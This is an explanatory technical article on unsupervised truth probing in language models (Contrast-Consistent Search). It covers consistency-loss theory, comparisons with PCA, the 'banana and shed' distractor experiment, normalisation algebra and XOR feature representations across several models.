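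One likely reason normalisation failed to hide the negation is that the probes in the table were small neural networks with 100 hidden units. Subtracting an average stops a linear probe from cleanly separating the two halves, but a nonlinear probe can still use other differences, such as how the activations spread out around the average. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes in the other settings they tried, but the table is weaker evidence about the linear probes that most later work uses.

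They also argue that no test of logical consistency could be sufficient. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability require that

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

A probe could give one half of each pair the probability that x is true and commonly believed, and the other half the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. These probabilities always add up to one, as the consistency loss requires. A probe for whether most people believe x also meets this requirement, as long as either most people believe x or most people believe its negation.

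A stricter loss could also require the probabilities of combined statements to follow the laws of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann expect such requirements to rule out some properties but leave many candidates besides truth. A person's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still wrong. Theorem 1 covers every possible labelling, most of them meaningless, while this argument identifies rivals to truth that a language model could plausibly represent.

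Roger measured how many directions in real activations pass the CCS test. After training one probe, Roger trained a second whose direction was at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, with one probe per round trained on all the datasets together, accuracy was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, and it declined only slightly over the remaining rounds.

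Directions at right angles can still sort the texts the same way. Suppose that every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false text (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three axes then separates them perfectly, although the data contain only one distinction. The reply below Roger's post raised this objection, suggesting that the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, which many different boundaries could separate.

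Another of Roger's tests seems to support that view. When Roger removed the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. But other commenters showed that the same thing happens with many kinds of data, so it is weak evidence about language models in particular. Roger's experiments show that the loss does not determine a unique direction, but not whether the 20 probes would disagree about which answers are true.

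### What decides which feature wins

If probes for different features can have the same loss, something else must determine which one training finds. These other influences, called inductive biases, include the linear form of the probe, the way training adjusts it, the wording of the prompt, and the arrangement of the activations. Several results suggest that salience matters most.

One of these results was already in the original CCS paper's data. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA on contrast differences is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, although PCA has no consistency loss. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. The percentage slightly overstates how close PCA comes, because random guessing already gives about 50% accuracy, but PCA still achieves more than 90% of CCS's improvement over chance.

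PCA does contain something similar to the two terms of the CCS loss. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the projections of the two normalised halves onto a direction. PCA looks for the direction along which the difference s⁺ − s⁻ has the greatest variance, which is

average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of (s⁺ · s⁻)

The first two averages are large when the projections are far from zero, so they measure confidence. The last one adds to the total when s⁺ and s⁻ have opposite signs, so it measures consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this breakdown to Nora Belrose and co-workers. PCA's success therefore shows that the CCS loss adds little to what the variance of the contrast differences already provides, but it does not prove that opposite values are irrelevant.

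Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. In every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts.

They take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition contributes little. This evidence is fairly weak, because two good methods would tend to fail on the same difficult questions even if they worked differently. Other results from Chinchilla support that view more directly. On ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means matched or beat CCS at most layers tested, and their accuracy varied less between random starts.

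In Schouten and Bloem's tests on Llama-2-7b, removing the confidence term reduced accuracy the most. On statements about cities, for example, CCS reached 70% accuracy without the confidence term and 98% without the consistency term. The consistency term mainly made the results more stable. Without it, accuracy on film reviews varied across random starts with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With both terms, the variation almost disappeared.

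The confidence term pulls probes towards high-variance directions. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with the consistency term alone, almost none of each probe's direction lay within the first few principal components of the activations. Adding the confidence term raised that share.

This pull can help find truth because researchers build contrast pairs whose two halves differ as little as possible apart from the answer. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is therefore often among the largest that remain after normalisation. Schouten and Bloem give this as one reason salient directions tend to make accurate probes. The loss does not guarantee that this will hold for a new set of prompts.

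### A trade-off inside the objective

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tried to describe what CCS looks for without using probabilities. For a direction of length one, they calculate two numbers over all the contrast pairs:

σ_d² = average of (s⁺ − s⁻)²

σ_m² = average of (s⁺ + s⁻)²

The first measures how far apart the two halves of a pair lie along the direction. The second measures how far their midpoint lies from zero, so it is zero when the halves have equal and opposite projections.

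CCS needs a balance between the two because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Ignoring the constant b, projections of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Projections of 6 and 4 are just as far apart, but they give 0.998 and 0.982, which are almost the same. Fry and colleagues therefore expected CCS to favour directions with a large σ_d² and a small σ_m², and they wrote this as a loss of their own:

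L_MD = (λ − 1) σ_d² + λ σ_m²

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 0, only the separation counts, and minimising the loss is the same as running PCA on contrast differences.

They compared the methods on five datasets, using activations from three models and counting the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA separately. The table gives the cosine similarity between each method's direction and those of 20 CCS probes, where 1 means identical directions.

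| Method | Average accuracy | Cosine similarity with CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| PCA on contrast differences | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

CCS scores only 0.78 against itself because different random starts lead to different probes. Against that baseline, 0.63 is a close match, so the trade-off seems to be a reasonable description of what CCS searches for. A different balance was more accurate than the one CCS finds, but Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose the better λ, so their loss is not a fully unsupervised replacement.

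PCA was slightly more accurate than CCS on average but pointed in a very different direction. This is compatible with the agreement that Farquhar and colleagues found, since two very different directions can still classify most questions the same way. But on activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS reached 83% accuracy and PCA only 75%, so the consistency condition may help in some cases.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs of a CCS probe as probabilities. On questions about a text passage, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, while the probe on the decoder gave outputs clustered around 0.5 and was right 98% of the time. The decoder probe could do this because a prediction depends only on which half of a pair scores higher, however small the gap.

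### The case for trusting the bias

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems. A language model represents almost none of the possible ways to label a set of questions. Supervised learning has a similar problem, because a finite set of labelled examples is compatible with every labelling of the remaining questions. Classifiers often generalise anyway, because their inductive biases favour some rules over others. On this view, the success of CCS depends on whether its biases usually favour truth.

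Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, argued that truth should be comparatively easy to find in a language model's activations. Representing truth should help a model predict text, because text that has been true so far will probably continue to be true. Neural networks also tend to represent useful features in simple ways. For example, a linear probe can often separate categories in the activations of image models trained without labels. Burns expected truth's logical structure to rule out most other features. A few "truth-like" features would remain, such as what a human would say, and Burns hoped that further tests could tell them apart.

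The results above give this defence some support. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset worked on others, and Roger found that a single CCS probe for all the datasets was about as accurate as separate ones. Roger also found that different random starts led to roughly the same direction on datasets the models could solve. Chance would not produce this pattern, so the method's biases do favour something these tasks have in common.

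Farquhar and colleagues reply that inductive biases can change with the prompt, the training algorithm and the model, and that no robust argument shows these biases will favour truth. They compare their theorems to an earlier machine learning result suggesting that algorithms cannot identify the separate factors behind a dataset without some supervision. Burns acknowledged that the original paper had not shown that CCS could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

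The datasets on which CCS did well cannot settle this disagreement. In most of them, the right answer was probably one of the most salient differences within the contrast pairs, so a bias towards truth and a bias towards whatever is salient would lead to much the same probe. To tell the two apart, we need prompts that contain something more salient than the right answer, such as the random words that Farquhar and colleagues added.

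## The banana and shed experiment

Burns and colleagues argued that truth is a salient feature of a model's activations, partly because CCS could often do well with little data, sometimes with a single contrast pair. Its results varied a lot between datasets, however. Farquhar and colleagues tested how salient truth is by adding another feature to the prompts that might be more salient than the right answer. They had already proved that a probe for a random feature can reach zero loss, and the experiment would show whether training finds such a probe.

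### The prompts

The standard prompt gives a film review, followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and the answer word. The modified prompt adds a full stop and either "Banana" or "Shed" at the end. The researchers randomly split the reviews into two equal groups and added "Banana" to one and "Shed" to the other, so the added word carries no information about the sentiment.

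Both halves of a contrast pair get the same word. If "I loved this movie." is in the Shed group, x⁺ ends in "positive. Shed" and x⁻ ends in "negative. Shed". As usual, the researchers read the activation at the last token, which is now part of the random word instead of the answer word.

One would expect CCS to ignore the random word, since it is the same in both halves of a pair. Suppose a probe detects only this word, giving 1 to every text that ends in "Shed" and 0 to every text that ends in "Banana". Its outputs for a pair are either both 1 or both 0, so they never add up to 1, and the consistency term is always 1, its worst possible value. The averaged prediction is always 0.5, so the probe cannot sort the reviews into two groups.

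To sort them by the random word, a probe has to reverse its output when the answer word changes:

| Text ends in | Probe that detects the word | Probe that sorts reviews by the word |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Banana | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency term for each pair | 1 | 0 |

The probe in the last column is the one from Theorem 1, with h(q) equal to 1 for reviews in the Shed group. A linear probe can approximate it only if the activations combine the random word with the answer word.

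### Models, datasets and controls

Farquhar and colleagues used three models. Chinchilla predicts text from left to right, and they took its activations from layer 30. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters and was one of the models in the original CCS paper. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions. For both T5 models, they used the encoder's output.

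They used three of the ten datasets from the original paper: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), and DBpedia (choosing a text's topic from two options). They excluded the others for legal reasons or because the original paper reported poor accuracy on them. In BoolQ the random word follows "True" or "False", and in DBpedia it follows the number of the choice. They balanced the labels and dropped any pair with a text longer than 512 tokens.

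Farquhar and colleagues used a single prompt per dataset, after finding that using several made little difference. They trained each method from 50 random starts on the standard prompts and on the modified ones. They used a random, untrained probe as the lower baseline and logistic regression trained on the correct labels as the upper baseline.

The ceiling shows the accuracy of logistic regression, a supervised probe, on its training data. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so the probe can fit its training labels partly by memorising them. High accuracy on the modified prompts is therefore weak evidence that the sentiment is still easy to read once the random word is added.

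The experiment's main addition was distractor accuracy, which measures how often a probe's output matches the random word. Ground-truth accuracy measures how often the output matches the sentiment of the review. Without distractor accuracy, a probe that had learned the random word would look the same as one that had learned nothing.

Suppose there are 400 reviews, with 100 for each combination of word and sentiment. A probe that sorts them perfectly by word puts 200 reviews in each group, 100 positive and 100 negative, so its ground-truth accuracy is 50%. No probe can score highly on both word and sentiment, because the correct outputs for the two are opposite on half of the reviews, and the probe must get one of them wrong. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 150%, for example 100% and 50%, or 75% and 75%.

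### Results on film reviews

All the unsupervised methods had high ground-truth accuracy on Chinchilla's activations for the standard film-review prompts. On the modified prompts, their ground-truth accuracy fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means had high distractor accuracy, meaning they sorted the reviews by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

The 50 CCS starts differed only in the probe's initial parameters. A substantial number reached 100% distractor accuracy, while others did not detect the random word. Since ground-truth accuracy was at chance, the starts that missed the random word had generally not detected the sentiment either.

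Schouten and Bloem offer a likely explanation for such splits, although they did not test random words. Instead of training CCS, they directly calculated how consistently each direction separates the two halves of a pair. One direction scored much higher than the rest on datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy from every starting point, while the scores were spread over several directions on datasets where accuracy depended on the starting point. Adding a random word to the prompts creates at least one more direction that competes with sentiment, so CCS could well find different directions from different starting points.

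Farquhar and colleagues also plotted the activations along the first three principal components. With standard prompts, the reviews separate by sentiment. With modified prompts, they group most prominently by random word, but there is still a weaker grouping by sentiment. This plot is better evidence that the model still represented sentiment than the supervised ceiling is, because PCA does not use labels and so cannot fit them. PCA on contrast differences classifies by the first component alone, so the weaker grouping does not affect its classifications.

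With the modified prompts, the researchers also read the activation at least two tokens after the answer word, and the experiment had no condition in which every prompt ended in the same extra word. In Schouten and Bloem's tests on Amazon product reviews, the accuracy of PCA on contrast differences fell from 94% at the answer word to 53% at the full stop after it, though on film reviews it was 87% at both tokens. Reading a later token could explain why a method loses the sentiment, but not why a probe agrees with a word that the researchers assigned at random.

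### Other datasets and models

The clean result on film reviews did not hold everywhere. The table summarises what Farquhar and colleagues report for the modified prompts.

| Model | Dataset | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | IMDb | Random word | Random word from many starts, chance on sentiment |
| Chinchilla | BoolQ | Similar to IMDb | Similar to IMDb |
| Chinchilla | DBpedia | Mostly the correct answer | Correct answer from some starts, random word from others |
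| T5-11B | IMDb and BoolQ | Similar to Chinchilla, less accurate | Similar to Chinchilla, less accurate |
| T5-11B | DBpedia | Chance | Chance |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | All three | More resistant to the random word | Random word from some starts |

Two of these rows give little evidence about distractors. On BoolQ, Chinchilla's ground-truth accuracy was already fairly low with the standard prompts, so the random word had less room to reduce it. On DBpedia, the unsupervised methods were at chance for T5-11B with or without the random word. Logistic regression solved the task, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the information was present but not salient enough for the unsupervised methods. That conclusion is uncertain because the logistic regression score is a training accuracy.

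The Chinchilla result on DBpedia is an exception, and the PCA plot helps to explain it. The first component separates texts for which choice 1 is correct from those for which choice 2 is correct, and the second separates "Banana" from "Shed". PCA gives the right answers here because the feature for the correct choice varies more than the distractor, whereas the order is reversed for film reviews. A researcher without labels could not tell from the method alone which of the two cases applied.

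On this dataset, CCS was less reliable than PCA because some of its initializations produced probes for the random word, even though the correct answer was more salient. The consistency loss gave CCS no more protection against the distractor here than PCA had.

T5-FLAN-XXL is the other exception. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning "hardens" the activations so that unsupervised methods can still recover the right answer. T5-11B has the same architecture, so the comparison between the two models supports this. But it is a single pair of models, and the tuning may have included tasks very similar to the three tested. The protection was also incomplete, because CCS still found the random word from some initializations.

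### How artificial the distractor is

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a feature as drastic as "banana" or "shed" added at random to the end of every question is unlikely to occur in a real dataset. The word is also placed where it can interfere most. The methods read only the activation at the last token, and that activation depends strongly on which token it is, as with Marks and Tegmark's statements ending in "China".

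The distractor is also easy to remove once someone knows about it. Treating the prompts ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed" as two wordings and normalising each separately, as Burns and colleagues did with their prompts, would probably have removed most of the problem. The researchers instead normalised them together, as someone who had not noticed the difference would.

The best defence of the design is that the researchers controlled the distractor, so they could check exactly what each probe had learned. In a real dataset, a distractor would matter most when nobody had noticed it, and then nobody could measure a probe's distractor accuracy. The distractor was also assigned at random, so it cannot be a disguised form of the right answer, and a probe with 100% distractor accuracy has not found truth in some other sense.

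Distractors also occur in datasets that nobody designed to contain them. Schouten and Bloem studied the unmodified COPA dataset, which consists of questions about everyday causes and effects. The direction that their calculation rated highest tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For the event "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it put the answers "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" at opposite ends. The direction with the second-highest rating picked the right answers with 70% accuracy. The researchers found the distractor only by reading the examples with the most extreme values.

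The random-word experiment shows that these methods can fail completely, but not how often they fail in practice. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods could avoid distractors as trivial as "Banana" and "Shed". They then tested prompts that contain a character's opinion, which they consider more realistic.

### All the random starts, or only the best one

Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss probe out of ten, but Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 starts to measure how robust the methods are. A defender of CCS could object that this includes failed training runs that the original procedure would have discarded.

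The objection does not apply to PCA and k-means, which do not use the CCS loss and still found the random word in the film reviews. The procedure also could not help CCS on the film reviews with Chinchilla, because ground-truth accuracy was around 50% and no group of starts had found the sentiment.

This point has more force where some starts led to the right answer and others to the random word, as with Chinchilla on DBpedia. Keeping only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten would have given a single answer in each case. The published results show the accuracy of each start but not its loss, so we cannot tell which answer that would have been.

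Because the confidence term favours salient directions, the probe with the lowest loss would probably detect the more salient feature. On DBpedia that feature is the right answer, so selecting by loss would have made CCS look better than it does in the published results. On film reviews it is the random word, so CCS would have looked worse, with distractor accuracy reliably at 100% instead of probes splitting between the two features.

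### Replications

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiment on film reviews while developing a way to remove distractors. They used the same prompt but drew the two random words from a large collection of English text. Their main model was Mistral-7B, and they took activations from layer 24, about three quarters of the way through the model. For each setting, they trained 50 probes on 70% of the reviews and tested them on the rest.

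With random words in the prompts and the standard normalisation, the methods had the following ground-truth accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|
| CCS | 53% |
| PCA on contrast differences | 51% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% |

This experiment held out part of the data, so it gives better evidence than the original that the sentiment is still linearly readable when the prompt ends in a random word. The unsupervised methods missed the sentiment because the random word was more salient. As with Chinchilla, the first principal component separated the two words.

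Laurito and colleagues report that all their CCS probes had high accuracy on the random word and were at chance on sentiment, whereas the results on Chinchilla had split between training starts. The split therefore seems to depend on the model or training settings, but accuracy on sentiment fell in both experiments.

They also tested Gemma-7B, Phi-2, Phi-3, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each model, and describe the results as comparable to those for Mistral-7B. Their Phi-3 model was instruction-tuned, so other instruction-tuned models may not share T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance. Overall they found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had, but the difference came mainly from the prompts containing a character's opinion.

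All six of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. There appears to be no published replication with random words on any later model or any model larger than Chinchilla. Later research has focused on other distractors. Canavan and colleagues, for example, tested Llama 3.1 with features such as extra punctuation, a change of tense and a character who agrees with one of the answers.

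## How the random word survives normalisation

When Farquhar and colleagues published the banana and shed experiment, Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that the CCS result looked impossible. A probe that detects only the random word has a high loss. To get a low loss, it would have to reverse its output depending on the answer word, which normalisation should have removed from the activations.

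Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers who ran the experiment, replied that the model represents the combination of the answer word and the random word along a separate direction. Normalisation removes the direction for the answer word but not the one for the combination.

### What centring and subtraction leave

Three variables describe each text in the experiment, and each is either 1 or −1:

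- s is 1 if the answer word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative".
- b is 1 if the random word is "Shed" and −1 if it is "Banana".
- y is 1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Suppose that, apart from noise and anything all texts share, the activation is a sum of five vectors:

φ(x) = s·u₁ + b·u₂ + (s·b)·u₃ + (s·y)·u₄ + y·u₅

The product s·b is 1 when s and b match and −1 when they differ, so up to sign it is the XOR of the two words. The product s·y is 1 when the answer word matches the review's sentiment, which is exactly when the text is true.

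In x⁺ the answer word is "positive", so s is 1, and in x⁻ it is −1. If the words and sentiments are balanced, b and y average zero, so the mean of the x⁺ activations is u₁ and the mean of the x⁻ activations is −u₁. Each term then fares as follows:

| Term | What it tracks | In x⁺ after centring | In x⁻ after centring | In the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s·u₁ | Answer word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b·u₂ | Random word | b·u₂ | b·u₂ | 0 |
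| (s·b)·u₃ | Whether the two words match | b·u₃ | −b·u₃ | 2b·u₃ |
| (s·y)·u₄ | Whether the text is true | y·u₄ | −y·u₄ | 2y·u₄ |
| y·u₅ | Sentiment of the review | y·u₅ | y·u₅ | 0 |

Centring removes the answer word, and subtraction removes the random word and the sentiment. The contrast difference is therefore

c = 2b·u₃ + 2y·u₄

The random word reappears because b now multiplies u₃. Centring could not remove this term because s·b averages to zero. Among the texts that contain "positive", half end in "Shed" and have s·b = 1, and half end in "Banana" and have s·b = −1.

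An example with four numbers per activation makes this concrete. The first number is 5 or −5 depending on the answer word, the second is 3 or −3 depending on the random word, the third is 2 or −2 depending on whether they match, and the fourth is 1 or −1 depending on whether the text is true. (The example leaves out the sentiment term, which cancels anyway.)

| Review | Random word | x⁺ | x⁻ | Difference after centring |
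|---|---|---|---|---|
| I loved this movie. | Shed | (5, 3, 2, 1) | (−5, 3, −2, −1) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| I loved this movie. | Banana | (5, −3, −2, 1) | (−5, −3, 2, −1) | (0, 0, −4, 2) |
| I hated this movie. | Shed | (5, 3, 2, −1) | (−5, 3, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 4, −2) |
| I hated this movie. | Banana | (5, −3, −2, −1) | (−5, −3, 2, 1) | (0, 0, −4, −2) |

The third number of the difference gives the random word and the fourth gives the sentiment. Which one PCA picks depends mainly on their relative size.

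CCS works on the two centred halves separately, but the result is similar. Suppose θ points along u₃, which is at right angles to the other vectors, and θ · u₃ = 5. For a review in the Shed group, the probe gives x⁺ the probability σ(5) = 0.993 and x⁻ the probability σ(−5) = 0.007. For a review in the Banana group, the two probabilities swap. The probe detects whether the two words match, so it is very nearly the zero-loss probe from Theorem 1. Its averaged prediction sorts the reviews by random word.

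The formula also shows why CCS puzzled Marks more than PCA and k-means did. Suppose that u₃ points the same way as u₂ and is a tenth as long, meaning that the model represents "Shed" slightly more strongly after "positive" than after "negative". The difference still contains 2b·u₃, so PCA can sort the reviews by random word. But along this direction the two halves project to 1.1 and 0.9 times the same number, so they have the same sign and the consistency term is high. CCS can find the random word at a low loss only if part of u₃ lies outside the direction of u₂. Part of it probably did, since many CCS probes on Chinchilla's activations reached 100% distractor accuracy.

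### How much the algebra assumes

The formula may look like a convenient guess, but for the two words it always holds on average. There are four combinations of answer word and random word, and so four average activations, which a constant and the vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ can always reproduce exactly. If m stands for the average activation of a combination, then

u₃ = ¼ [m(positive, Shed) − m(negative, Shed) − m(positive, Banana) + m(negative, Banana)]

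This is zero only if changing "positive" to "negative" moves the average activation by exactly the same amount before "Shed" as before "Banana". There is no reason to expect this in a network with nonlinear layers, so some part of the random word will nearly always survive normalisation. The importance of that part depends on its size relative to u₄ and everything else in the difference.

Laurito and colleagues generalised this calculation to let the model combine the features by any two-valued function, such as XOR. Their version has an extra term for the interaction between truth and the random word, (s·y·b)·u₆ in the notation above, which survives normalisation and adds 2y·b·u₆ to the contrast difference. A probe along u₆ would classify every Shed review correctly and every Banana review incorrectly, or vice versa. Its accuracy would be 50% on both the sentiment and the random word, so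 it would look as if it had learned nothing. Some of the CCS probes that scored at chance on both could be of this kind, though nobody seems to have checked.

Dividing by standard deviations does not help either, because it changes the lengths of u₃ and u₄ without removing them. If the two halves have different standard deviations, a little of b·u₂ also stays in the difference, so the random word affects it in a second way.

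### Truth is an XOR too

Every term that survives in the difference is a product with the answer word s, including the term for truth. The sentence "the sentiment of this example is positive" is true of a good review and false of a bad one, so its truth depends on the review and the answer word together, as Shah pointed out in reply to Marks. A further normalisation step that removed every XOR with the answer word would remove truth along with the distractor, and the contrast differences would all be zero. Any repair has to remove the distractor term s·b and keep the truth term s·y. One way is to normalise groups of similar prompts separately.

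The point also weakens the original case for CCS. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would take opposite values in the two halves of a pair. But multiplying any two-valued feature of the question by the answer word gives a feature that does. For example, whether a review mentions an actor does not change between x⁺ and x⁻, but whether "mentions an actor" matches "says positive" does. The original case therefore holds only if the model represents few of these products, or represents them all more weakly than truth.

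### Marks's experiments

Shah's answer was based partly on PCA plots that the DeepMind team had not published, and Shah could not recall whether those plots showed the banana and shed prompts or another distractor. Marks thought models were very unlikely to represent the XOR of unrelated features and ran experiments to refute the idea, but reported in January 2024 that the results supported it.

The expectation was reasonable, because a model that represents two features separately does not automatically represent their XOR in a way a linear probe can read. If the four combinations of "has feature A" and "has feature B" are the corners of a square, a straight line can separate the corner where both are on, which gives A AND B, or the corner where both are off, which gives A OR B. The XOR is on at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. A linear probe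 can read the XOR only if the activations also vary in a third direction that depends on the combination.

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on about 3,000 statements about city locations, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada." Half contained a negation. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and read the activation at layer 14 on the final full stop. Linear probes trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest could detect the name, the negation and whether the statement was true. They could also detect the XOR of any two of these almost perfectly. One of those XORs was whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in the text. Marks chose it because a language model has no obvious use for it.

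In a further test, closer to CCS, Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, just as normalisation treats the two halves of a contrast pair. Linear probes could then no longer detect the negation, but they could still detect its XOR with the name and its XOR with truth. In the algebra above, "not" corresponds to the answer word and "Alice" to the random word.

Marks found the same pattern with the names at the end of the statement, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". These experiments show that a linear probe can read the combination, but not that the model uses it, as Marks also pointed out.

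To test whether probes could read the XOR merely because the activations have thousands of dimensions, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect the name and the negation, since the same token gets the same vector every time, but they did no better than 75% on their XOR.

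An accuracy of 75% means very little here, because a probe can reach it without any XOR in the activations. A probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is on is right for three of the four combinations and wrong only when both are on, so it scores 75% if the combinations are equally common.

This matters for an attempted replication reported in reply to Marks. It used a non-public model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the accuracy of a probe for their XOR varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. The person who ran the replication called the result preliminary, and so far it gives no evidence that the model represented the XOR. Another reply reported that, in the very small model Pythia-70m, an XOR probe exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of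 training.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Marks's title question, which was about arbitrary features. In LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes can read the XORs of several prominent features, most of which depend on single words. This may not hold for less prominent features or other models.

Models cannot represent the XORs of every set of features. Ten features have 45 pairwise XORs and more than a thousand XORs of two or more features, and that total roughly doubles with each added feature. A mathematical argument in the replies to Marks shows that making all of them linearly readable for n independent features takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features.

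### How a weak XOR can become the strongest signal

In Marks's plots, the negation lay along the first principal component and the name along the third. Their XOR was visible only from the sixth component on. The activations varied much less with the XOR than with either feature alone.

This may be consistent with the banana and shed experiment, in which the first component separated the random words, because Marks ran PCA on the activations themselves, while the unsupervised methods run on normalised contrast pairs. Centring and subtraction remove the features most likely to fill the first few components, such as the answer word, the random word's own direction and the topic of the review. A product with the answer word that ranks sixth or lower before these steps could rank first after them. In the example with four numbers, the third number varies less than the first two in the raw activations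 but more than anything else in the differences.

The position of the word probably adds to this. Farquhar and colleagues read the activation at the "Banana" or "Shed" token itself, whereas Marks's names stood at the start of the statement and the probes read the activation at the full stop at the end.

The low salience of XORs also helps explain why linear probes ever work on new data, a question that troubled Marks more than CCS did. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature a on texts where feature b is always 1. On those texts a and a·b are identical, so the probe will tend to use both directions. On texts where b is always −1, a·b equals −a. If activations vary equally along the two directions, their contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Marks's probes did much better. Those trained to detect truth on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements.

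Shah's explanation was that basic features are more salient than combinations of them. Suppose that activations vary twice as much along a as along a·b, and that the probe weights each direction in proportion. On the training texts the two directions contribute 4 and 1, for a total score of 5. When b changes, they contribute 4 and −1, so the score falls to 3 and the probe is less confident but still right.

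Shah predicted how normalisation would affect a probe trained to tell "true" from "false" on texts ending in "banana" and then tested on texts ending in "shed". Without normalisation, the probe should be about 100% accurate. If normalisation has first removed the direction for "true" and "false", the probe can only use the XOR of that label and the last word. The XOR reverses when the last word changes, so accuracy should be about 0%. Shah did not report running exactly this test.

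### An XOR that is stronger than truth

Marks found that probes trained on unnegated statements transferred less well to negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the truth of a statement with two directions. Along a general direction, t_G, true and false statements separate in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Along a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, the order reverses when the statement is negated. The feature along t_P is the XOR of truth and negation, a combination that is not weak in this case. They prefer these two directions to separate ones for affirmative and negated statements because some statements, such as comparisons between two numbers, need not behave like either kind. Schouten and Bloem replicated the finding that truth and negation share a subspace.

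Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how large this XOR is in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated. A direction fitted to the affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked a true negated statement below a false one more than nine times out of ten. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model did represent their truth in a usable form.

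In this model, the directions from false to true for affirmative and for negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. Up to a common factor, they are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, where t_G represents truth and t_P represents the XOR of truth and negation. The negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, by a factor of roughly one and a half if the two false-to-true directions are about equally long.

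Vicidomini then applied an unsupervised method closely related to PCA on contrast differences. It took pairs of true and false statements, some pairs affirmative and some negated, and found the dominant direction of the differences between the two statements in each pair. This calculation does not depend on which statement is true. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G, so a classifier along it would be right about either affirmative or negated statements and wrong about the other kind.

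The structure matches that of the banana and shed experiment. Truth differs within each pair, as the answer word does there, and both halves share the negation, as they share the random word. The shared feature cancels in the difference, but its product with truth remains and dominates. This happens without anyone adding an odd word to the prompts. However, this is one small model, and negation affects a statement's truth, unlike the word "Banana".

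### Why a model would represent XORs

One family of explanations, which includes Shah's original guess, holds that XORs are useful to the model. If a and b are each 1 or −1, any function of them is a weighted sum of a constant, a, b and a·b. For example, (1 + a + b + a·b)/4 is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A model that stores a·b alongside a and b therefore gives its later layers access to every logical combination of the two features. This explanation is most convincing for negation, because working out whether a negated sentence is true requires an XOR.

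It is harder to see why a model would need an XOR of "Alice" and "not". Perhaps early layers compute many combinations before it is clear which ones will be useful for the rest of the text. But Marks pointed out that a model that computes useless XORs indiscriminately should also compute XORs of XORs, unless something stops it, and it cannot have room for all of those.

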